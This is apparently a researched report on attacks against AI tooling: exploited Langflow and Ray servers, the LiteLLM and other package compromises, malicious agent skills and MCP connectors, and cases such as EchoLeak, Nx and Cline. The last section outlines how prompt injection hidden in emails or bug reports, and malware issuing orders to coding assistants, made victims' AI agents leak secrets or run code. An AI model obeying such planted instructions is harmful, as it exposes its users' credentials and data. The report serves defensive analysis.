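On May 20, eight days after VulnCheck put a decoy online, the first intruder entered it through CVE-2026-5027. Over the next two weeks, the intruder installed a credential collector, software for relaying traffic and a remote-control tool, and scheduled an hourly task to keep access. The credential collector ran on May 30 and took about 20 seconds to gather credentials and send them out.

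VulnCheck did not list the flaw as exploited until June 8, the day its staff investigated the decoy. The next day Caitlin Condon, who leads its security research, said that attackers had written what looked like test files. The later account shows a much more serious intrusion that had begun 19 days before the listing. Dates in such catalogs mark when somebody noticed the attacks, which may have begun well before.

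The second intruder, who wanted computing power, broke into another decoy on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after the fix, and was mining cryptocurrency by May 29. On June 10 the intruder switched off the system's audit log, which left a gap in the investigators' records. Two weeks later the intruder was using the decoy to scan for new targets, and then moved on to another machine.

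Updating Langflow does not necessarily keep out an attacker who got in earlier. Another flaw, CVE-2026-33497, let outsiders read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret key it uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who copied that key could probably keep creating valid logins after the update, so CrowdSec tells owners to replace the key as well. CrowdSec recorded attempts to exploit this flaw from 275 IP addresses between August 19 and August 31.

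### How many real servers fell

Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful uses of three flaws, but all were on VulnCheck's decoys, so they do not show what happened on real servers. One intruder can also exploit the same decoy many times. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* described these as 15,000 attacks "successfully exploiting Langflow instances", which a reader could easily take to mean 15,000 victims.

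Clark wrote that about 7,000 servers were "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017. The Stack, citing Censys, gives the same number for exposed Langflow servers, so Clark's figure may count servers that attackers could reach rather than servers they had attacked. VulnCheck's internet searches found only hundreds of Langflow servers still running with a known flaw, with more in the United States than in any other country.

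Intruders have very likely stolen keys from real servers too, since those who scan the whole internet would find real servers as easily as decoys. But Sysdig and VulnCheck name no victims in their accounts of these attacks, and a small team whose test server leaked a key might never connect the leak with a later bill.

### Ray and LangGraph

Attacks on Ray came earlier, and the evidence of harm was stronger. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and run models. Anyone who could reach a cluster's control service could submit jobs without logging in. Researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw. It said that Ray was designed to run users' code on a trusted private network, and that whoever set up the network was responsible for keeping strangers out.

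In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open control service since September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, where the intruders mined cryptocurrency and could read database passwords and keys for services such as OpenAI. Many scanning tools did not warn owners because the CVE was marked as disputed. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own job-scheduling features to spread mining software between clusters. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet.

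Anyscale's point about the design was reasonable, since the system is meant to run code. But its position depended on owners following the security advice, and a great many did not. Langflow's maintainers have accepted most of their comparable problems as flaws and released fixes, so owners at least get a warning and an update to install.

By June 2026, researchers had a proof of concept for flaws found that year in LangGraph, a code library for building agents, but nobody had reported attacks using them. One likely reason is that developers build LangGraph into their own applications, which have different pages and logins, so attackers cannot find the vulnerable ones with a single scan. These differences would also make it hard for researchers to build a convincing decoy to catch attacks, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred than it would be for Langflow.

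### Three days to patch

CISA's main response to faster exploitation is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on June 10, 2026, which sets federal agencies' patching deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason to patch quickly, because it may leave defenders less time between a fix and an attack. Each deadline depends on four factors. CISA publishes three of them for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach its system.

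Each factor has two possible values, producing what the security company Tenable describes as a 16-tier table. Few flaws should fall into the most urgent tier, which carries a three-day deadline and requires a search for earlier intruders. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws did, according to Paubox, an email security company.

CISA has given agencies less time to deal with newer Langflow entries. They had 21 days for CVE-2025-3248 and 14 days each for CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291. The three flaws that CISA listed after the directive each had a three-day deadline, including CVE-2026-9198, as NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* records.

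A three-day deadline is still slow compared with the attacks in March. Under the new rule, agencies would have had to fix CVE-2026-33017 by March 28, ten days after the first attempts to exploit it. CISA can also take much longer to list a vulnerability. It added CVE-2025-34291 about four months after VulnCheck had reported exploitation, and CVE-2026-0770 about five months after. Because listings can come so late, searching for earlier intruders may protect agencies more than the deadline does. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, although CISA recommends the approach to everyone.

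Langflow's maintainers have also sometimes been slow to release fixes. Researchers reported CVE-2026-0768 in July 2025, and it became public six months later as a zero-day. In January 2026, Tenable reported CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that could give an outsider control of the server. The fix probably took about three months. The Stack wrote that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw, but it also gives version 1.9.0 as the fix, and CrowdSec dates that version to April 14.

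The same version fixed CVE-2026-33017, according to *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026). If these dates are right, the finished version came out six days after agencies' April 8 deadline. Before the release, agencies could install a pre-release version, if there was one, or follow Sysdig's advice to block access to the vulnerable feature.

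Organisations that run Langflow have to keep updating it as new flaws are found. A company that moved to version 1.9.0 in April needed 1.9.1 to close CVE-2026-55255 and 1.10.1 to close CVE-2026-9198. On October 18, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit another critical flaw. Ten days later IBM announced four more, two of which scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. Only version 1.13.0 fixed them, and IBM offered no temporary workaround, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026). Few organisations patch that quickly. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, and Paubox reports a median of 43 days to deal fully with a flaw in CISA's catalog.

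Sysdig and Sherlock both recommend keeping Langflow off the open internet or behind a separate login, a measure that depends less on speed. Most of the attackers described here found their targets by scanning and could not have reached a server protected this way.

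## How has malicious code entered the packages, skills and connectors that agents use?

Installing updates quickly helps protect a Langflow server, but it also exposes users sooner when an update is malicious. Attackers have used supply-chain attacks to reach users of AI agents through code packages, skills and MCP servers. The evidence is much better for packages, because registries keep records and the software's makers publish investigations.

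### The LiteLLM packages of March 24, 2026

On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM can run as a gateway, and it is also a Python library that lets developers' programs call any provider's models in the same way. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include it, so it runs on many machines whose owners didn't choose to install it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), it is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

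The attackers gained the ability to publish LiteLLM by way of Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known flaws, which LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. In *Security Townhall Updates*, a written version of a meeting that LiteLLM's two founders held with users, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain what they think went wrong. The build system always fetched the newest Trivy, so it picked up a copy that attackers had altered. The scan shared an environment with the steps that publish releases, and the altered scanner could read the long-lived publishing credentials that LiteLLM kept there as ordinary settings.

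The attackers used those credentials to bypass LiteLLM's build process and upload their own packages. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, reports that the security company Endor Labs compared the PyPI version with the public source code and found 12 extra lines in one file. Those lines never appeared on GitHub, so customers who read the source code there before installing would not have seen them.

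Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, ran it every time Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, settings files, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose web address looked like LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run software together, the code also read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in it.

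The attack was discovered because of a bug in the malware. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI research service, had a machine crash after an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, installed LiteLLM as a dependency. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware started a second copy of Python, which triggered the malware again and started another copy, and so on until the machine failed. The engineer traced the cause with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI.

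Without the bug, the theft would have been silent, and the packages might have stayed up longer. Somebody would probably still have noticed soon, since Endor Labs found the altered code the same day and PyPI received 13 reports from users. Somebody also tried to slow the response. When users began discussing the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion, and the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

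### How long the packages were available

Published accounts of how long the compromised LiteLLM package was available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. PyPI, which runs the registry, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, which blocks downloads. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, gives an upload at 10:39 UTC and a quarantine at 13:38, just under three hours later. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives the same times.

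LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined the package after "about 40 minutes", and many news reports repeated this, but it does not fit PyPI's records. Forty minutes from the first upload would have ended at 11:19. PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58 if counted from version 1.82.7, and it is unlikely to have quarantined the package before anyone reported it.

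The five-hour figure comes from the maintainers' warning, which asked everyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. They chose 16:00 because they and PyPI had finished deleting the bad versions by then. That is a sensible margin for a warning but too long as an estimate of how long people could download the packages. A company that searched its logs for only the first 40 minutes could have missed most of the period in which it might have installed a bad version.

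### Downloads, installations and victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000 for "a compromised version", so its figure may cover only one of the two. PyPI's total averages roughly 780 downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 installations of LiteLLM in a normal minute. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were "unpinned", meaning they were set to use the newest version rather than a particular one.

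The number of infected machines is probably much smaller than the number of downloads. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day for a single company. Some downloaded copies of 1.82.7 may never have run the malicious code, which ran only when a program loaded the gateway component. Endor Labs' closer analysis of the code does not support, for either version, PyPI's report that the malware ran on installation.

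The maintainers say the malware did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway. The image was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. Many of the gateways that companies use every day, which hold all their providers' keys, were therefore probably unaffected. The malware was more likely to reach developers' own computers and the servers on which they build software.

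Few victims are known by name. FutureSearch confirmed an infection and said the damage was minimal. Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM compromise. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled "numerous" cases connected with the wider campaign, but it does not give a number or distinguish the cases that began with LiteLLM.

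### From a stolen token to extortion

The campaign began about a month earlier. Endor Labs says that on February 28 an autonomous bot exploited a weakness in Trivy's automated build process and stole an access token. Aqua Security repaired the visible damage but left some of the access in place, and TeamPCP used it three weeks later. This account could be true even if the bot did not belong to TeamPCP, since the group could have exploited an opening that someone else had made.

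According to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers moved from Trivy to packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, then to Aqua's internal code repositories and to Checkmarx, another security company, before reaching PyPI. Endor Labs counted five code-sharing services affected in five days. At each step, the malware stole credentials that could give access to the next target. Security scanners were a particularly good starting point for the attackers because developers run them automatically and give them access to nearly everything.

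On March 23, a contributor to a public security mailing list warned that the Trivy attack was continuing and seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, replied the next day with the news that LiteLLM packages had been compromised. A developer who read the first message had only about a day to pin the version of Trivy in use and replace any passwords it could access.

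TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attacks, and the code supports the claim. Endor Labs found that the LiteLLM malware used the same control server as earlier attacks in the campaign, gave its hidden files the same names, and contacted the server at the same 50-minute interval. An imitator could have copied the names and the interval from published reports, but using the group's own server would have been much harder, and a rival who wanted to keep the stolen data would have had no reason to do it.

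On March 27 the attackers put similar malware into telnyx, a package for making phone calls and sending messages. This time, reports from trusted volunteers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, but telnyx was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM had been. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported it, and an automatic response can shorten only the time after the first report.

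Google says the thieves made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware gangs and groups that steal data for extortion. Google's account is the best evidence that the campaign led to further crimes, because it draws on investigations inside victims' systems. But it covers Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM together, so it doesn't establish that any particular extortion case began with a LiteLLM download.

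### The 2,500 organisations

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a much larger estimate, that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines (the automated systems that test and publish software). SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected. CloudSEK described its figures as a reconstruction of who had been exposed, and said others needed to verify them.

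That total mainly measures the Trivy compromise, which began on March 19, rather than the LiteLLM one. SOCRadar (2026), another security company, found that 95% of the organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. If so, only about 125 of the 2,500 first appeared afterwards. Some of the earlier organisations may also have installed LiteLLM and lost credentials a second time, so LiteLLM may have affected more than 125.

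SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 items as captured files, not pipelines, and a single pipeline that ran repeatedly over five days could have produced many of them. StepSecurity analysed the same disclosure and counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, according to the security company Corgea (2026), which warned against blaming LiteLLM alone. The number of secrets is a better guide to possible harm than the number of files. Some of the secrets would have expired or been test values, though, and nobody has published how many the attackers used.

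### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the publishing steps from the security scans, began to lock the versions of the tools they used, and signed their Docker images so that customers could check where they came from. But seven months later attackers published another malicious version, and this time LiteLLM's own system built and signed it.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's account of its investigation, traces the attack to a mistake on May 27. An employee put a configuration file in a public code repository, and the file contained the master key for an experimental LiteLLM platform that ran coding agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file. It also decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never cancelled the master key.

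On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform had a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository, when it should have been a limited token made for the purpose. The attacker used it to steal more credentials, including two engineers' tokens, and searched the company's other systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

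The attacker then tried to get approval for a change that would make the publishing system take its package from a malicious source. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Publishing a release also normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

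Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement in any case. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave a less suspicious record. The change earlier that week therefore made the attack harder to notice, but the attack was probably possible without it. The decisive mistakes were leaving the key uncancelled and giving the token behind it excessive rights. The agent platform needed to propose code changes, but it could also rewrite the company's release process.

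Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. The company's staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI version frozen by 13:23. The Docker images took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. The official Docker image had protected customers in March, but this time those who downloaded its new version were exposed. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

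The October malware stole much the same things as the March version, and more. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the security company SafeDep found it also collected passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and model providers' keys, which it took directly from the LiteLLM gateway's database. The March version could find such keys only if they appeared in settings and files.

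Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attack is believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", which treats the number of downloads as a number of people. Wiz had better evidence of harm, because it found that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. At least some of the downloads had therefore led to thefts.

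Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. The target and the kind of malware resemble the March attack, but other criminals could learn from TeamPCP's success, and the point of entry was different.

The signature on the October release was genuine. Signing would have exposed the March packages, because those attackers had stolen a publishing password but did not control the build system. Signing can't help when the attacker controls the system that signs. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with a method that keeps no long-term key. That leaves less to steal, but it would not stop someone who can use the real build system to publish a release.

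PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore any version published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out every malicious LiteLLM and telnyx release described here, since each was available for less than four hours. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so two popular updating tools exempt security updates. That is reasonable as long as the tool can tell a genuine fix from a release that only looks like one. PyPI also advises developers to use lock files, which record the exact version and digital fingerprint of each package.

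Attackers have also compromised packages other than LiteLLM. In May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python package of the AI company Mistral, according to another LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026). Attackers have used some altered packages to give instructions to coding assistants on victims' machines. But most of the malware in these cases would have worked just as well in packages unrelated to AI.

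### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attacking through a skill takes less expertise than attacking through an existing package. An attacker who wants to alter the LiteLLM package has to steal a publishing credential, whereas anybody could publish a skill on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. The attacker then had to persuade people to install it.

Koi Security, a company that checks add-on software, reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), it reported that 341 of them (about 12%) were malicious and that 335 of those came from one campaign. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video utilities. Their instructions told the user to first install another program that the skill supposedly needed. On Apple computers, that program was a known password stealer.

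VirusTotal reported that month that it had examined more than 3,000 skills from the same marketplace and found hundreds with malicious features, over 300 of them from a single account. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which is part of the same company as VirusTotal, said the packages posed as OpenClaw skills but contained hidden routines to run unauthorised code. These two reviews covered overlapping sets of skills, so adding their totals could count some skills twice.

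The 12% share mostly reflects one attacker in a small, new marketplace, who could publish hundreds of near-identical skills with almost no effort. Without the main campaign, Koi's count falls to six malicious skills among 2,522, or roughly 0.2%. People do not choose skills at random, but a user who did would have faced a 12% risk at the time. The counts do not show how many people installed a malicious skill, followed its instructions and lost a password.

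Google also describes how some legitimate skills handle passwords insecurely, for example by leaving them where other software can read them. Such a skill steals nothing itself, but an attacker could collect the exposed password through prompt injection, a malicious skill or ordinary password-stealing malware. The developer can fix this flaw in an update, but the right response to a malicious skill is to remove it and replace every credential it could have reached.

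### What scanning can catch

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal check every skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature uses an AI model to work out what a skill's code would do, looking for unauthorised network connections, malicious programs and unsafe instructions. ClawHub approves skills that seem harmless, adds warnings to doubtful ones and blocks those that seem malicious.

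This is a better method than searching only for known malware, because a newly written skill would not match anything seen before. It should also catch the cheapest attacks, such as hundreds of copies with the same hidden download. Other attacks would be harder to catch:

- A skill can contain no malicious code at all and direct the user to a program on another website, as the ClawHavoc skills did. The scanner has to judge whether the instruction is suspicious, and plenty of legitimate software asks users to install something first.
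- The skill may fetch part of its instructions from the internet when it runs. Its author can keep them harmless during the check and change them afterwards.
- The harmful part may be ordinary English. "Send a copy of the report to this address" could be theft in one skill and the whole purpose of another.

When OpenClaw's developers announced the scanning, they acknowledged that it would not catch everything and that a carefully hidden prompt injection might get through. The scanning also doesn't protect people who install skills from other websites or directly from a code repository. No one has published figures on how many malicious skills the scanner has missed, and such figures would be hard to produce because someone would first have to find those skills by another method.

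### How common malicious skills are

In the largest count, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories for its threat report on the first half of 2026, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). Over that period, the number of skills ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000.

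At the end of the period, ESET judged roughly one skill in 300 to be malicious and about one in 36 to be suspicious. The fivefold rise in malicious skills does not necessarily mean that the chance of meeting one rose fivefold, because the total number of skills was also growing quickly and ESET's detection may have improved.

ESET's "malicious" group also includes skills openly advertised to attackers, as well as traps for unsuspecting users. One set was described as a tool for authorised security testing but could also steal credentials and keep highly privileged access to a machine. The file alone doesn't show whether a person who downloads such a skill is a criminal, a legitimate tester or a victim. The "suspicious" group includes thousands of skills that someone could easily adapt for an attack, but the same is true of much ordinary software.

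In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and analysed 31,132 of them. Their program searched the code for risky patterns, then used a language model to judge what each skill was doing. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. In 5.2%, it found serious patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

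They also tested the program's accuracy. When it flagged a skill, it was right 86.7% of the time, and it found 82.5% of the skills it should have flagged. These errors nearly cancel out, so if the test sample was typical, the true share of vulnerable skills would be about 27%. But these accuracy figures apply only to vulnerabilities, which a skill can have without its author intending harm. The 5.2% figure is an inference about the author's intent, which is much harder to check from code.

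In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues started with 98,380 skills from two community registries and counted a skill as malicious only after checking how it behaved. They confirmed 157 malicious skills and attributed 54.1% of them to a single actor who published imitations of known brands. After the researchers reported their findings, the registries removed 93.6% of the malicious skills within 30 days.

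| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Review of one marketplace during a large campaign |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 in public repositories | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | ESET's own classification, including tools made for attackers |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | About 1,600 suspected | 5.2% | Serious patterns in code and instructions |
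| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% | Confirmed behaviour |

The share of skills flagged as suspicious from patterns is more than 30 times the share confirmed as malicious from behaviour. Part of this gap must come from skills that request wide access for legitimate reasons. But the confirmed figure is probably too low, because a malicious skill can run harmlessly while researchers observe it or activate only for certain victims. A few malicious skills per thousand seems the most reasonable estimate for a typical large collection outside a major campaign. Anyone who installs dozens of skills from unknown authors would still take a real risk, especially with an assistant that can read all their files.

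### The connector that copied email

The clearest case of a malicious connector came earlier. The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark had not published the package. In September 2025, Koi Security reported in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025) that the server had been sending copies of its users' email to an address linked to its author.

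According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that put the extra address in the blind-copy field of every message. When an agent used the connector to send an email, the connector sent it and reported success, so neither the agent nor the recipient had any reason to notice a second copy. The messages could have included password resets, invoices and anything else a business sends automatically.

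The package shows why checking software only at installation is not enough. A company could have read every line of version 1.0.15, correctly judged it safe and then received the altered version in a routine update. Because the connector needed access to the messages to work, the attacker didn't have to steal a password or break out of any restrictions.

The code shows what the package would do to any email sent through it, but the number of victims is much less certain. Koi found about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organisations were using the connector, assuming that about a fifth of the downloads represented active use. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would have kept copying email until their owners removed them.

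Larger studies of MCP servers have mostly measured weaknesses. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2%. A specialised scanner also flagged 5.5% of the servers it tested for "tool poisoning", where a tool's description contains text that could mislead the model reading it. A flag does not show that the tool's author meant to deceive anyone. Such a scan would also have missed postmark-mcp, whose tool description was accurate but omitted the theft carried out in the code.

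## Have attackers turned organisations' own AI agents against them?

Attackers have turned organisations' own AI agents against them in a small number of cases, and several of those are less certain than the news coverage suggests. The postmark-mcp connector stole email through its own code while the agent using it worked normally. In the cases below, attackers tried to make the victim's own AI do the damage, either through prompt injection or by giving it orders from a computer they already controlled.

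| Case | How the victim's AI came into it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Instructions in an email to an office assistant | Researchers demonstrated it; no known victim |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A destructive instruction inside a coding assistant's official release | A real attempt, which failed according to Amazon |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware that told installed coding assistants to look for secrets | Successful |
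| Cline, early 2026 | Probably instructions in a message to an agent that handled bug reports | Someone published an altered release; the agent's part is likely but unproven |
| GTG-50020, disclosed September 2026 | Instructions planted in an AI vendor's evaluation system | Successful, according to Anthropic |
| Binance, October 2026 | An internal AI tool that helped the intruders reach two engineers' computers | A successful theft; the tool's exact part is unclear |

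### EchoLeak, a demonstration

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and messages. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. The instructions took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal files. Copilot then wrote an answer that made the employee's software send confidential details to the attacker.

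Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. An earlier attack on Copilot worked only if the employee clicked a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher showed in February 2024 that an email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from an inbox and put it in that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

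Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The flaw's severity scores don't measure whether it was exploited. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

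Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. They mean that the researchers attacked a product thousands of businesses were using. They also report that nobody had exploited it in the wild, so in MITRE ATLAS's terms it was an exercise.

The lack of known victims does not prove that there were none. Microsoft could search its own Copilot records for similar emails, but outsiders would have to trust the result. A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, shows why victims might not notice such a theft themselves. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The stolen data left from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have had no record of it. By contrast, a company whose Langflow server is attacked can examine that server. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August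 2025, and again there was no public evidence of victims.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the code editor VS Code. The instruction told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations, but only some of those users would have received the altered version.

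In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the problem to an access token with more rights than it needed, which let the attacker change the extension's public code. Amazon confirmed that it had distributed the altered version, but said a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so it had changed nothing on customers' systems. The company cancelled the credentials and released a clean version.

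If Amazon is right, the attacker's mistake prevented the damage. The assistant never received the instruction, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have followed it. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they could have done much more harm with the access they had. Attackers often make such claims, but this one is plausible because Amazon had already sent the attacker's code to its customers.

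The next month, attackers did succeed in using developers' coding assistants. On August 26, 2025, they used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The versions were available for a little over five hours. When a developer installed one, the malware collected passwords and keys. It also checked whether the machine had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets.

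The EchoLeak researchers had to disguise their instructions as part of an email, but the Nx malware was already running with the developer's rights, so it could start the assistant and give it orders just as the developer would. A better defence against prompt injection would not have helped much, because the malware's orders arrived as the user's own instructions.

The malware posted what it found to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts, which gave investigators unusually good evidence. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets. Wiz counted 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 affected repositories. Wiz's totals include later stages of the attack, in which the thieves used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

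These totals overstate what the assistants contributed. The malware's ordinary code stole many of the most valuable credentials, such as GitHub tokens, without using the assistants. Only about a third of the infected machines that GitGuardian examined had an AI assistant installed, and some assistants refused the request. Most of the theft would probably have happened without AI. Still, Nx is a confirmed case in which assistants on real victims' machines followed an attacker's instructions.

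The attackers may have used the assistants partly to save effort, since a short request in English can replace a long list of file names and locations. They may also have hoped that security software would be less likely to flag a program the developer uses every day, though both motives are guesses.

### What happened at Cline, and in what order

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

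In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) explains that an outsider could put instructions in a report and get the agent to run the outsider's code. That code could tamper with files that Cline's build system reused for nightly test releases, and so steal the credentials for publishing them. The outsider could also use those credentials to publish the main version of Cline.

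Khan's timeline, which includes Cline's messages, gives a different order of events from the usual account, in which Khan published this demonstration and an attacker then copied it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) follows the usual account, with disclosure on February 9 and exploitation of "the same flaw" eight days later.

- **January 1, 2026:** Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately. Three further attempts to reach the company by February 7 got no useful answer.
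- **January 31 to February 3:** Cline's nightly builds failed in an unusual way. The failures matched traces left by Cacheract, a tool that Khan had earlier published for demonstrating this kind of tampering.
- **February 9:** Khan published the article. Cline removed the agent the same day and set about replacing its credentials.
- **February 10:** An anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have publishing credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all.
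- **February 17:** Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline then discovered that it had deleted the wrong token on February 9 and left the exposed one active.

The vulnerable agent was removed eight days before the unauthorised version came out on February 17, so the attacker cannot have exploited the flaw that day. The attacker used a token that had probably been stolen earlier, and the failed builds suggest that somebody was already tampering with Cline's system more than a week before Khan's article. A second person could have stolen the token in the hours between the article and the fix, but no published evidence points to that.

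Even so, published research may well have helped the attacker. Khan's tool was public, as was Aikido Security's research describing the same kind of mistake in how developers set up such agents. But the article about Cline was most likely published after the intrusion. It seems to have prompted Cline to fix the flaw, after five weeks of private messages had failed to do so.

Many reports also overstate how certain it is that the attacker got in through the AI agent. Khan called this "the most obvious path" but could not confirm it, and did not know whether the person behind the failed builds was a criminal or another researcher. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran the code every time. The Hacker News (2026) described Khan's attack sequence and wrote that "this is exactly what happened". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says more cautiously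 that an unknown actor "reportedly" used prompt injection. Cline itself confirmed that someone used a stolen token to publish the release, but the evidence that the theft began with prompt injection is circumstantial.

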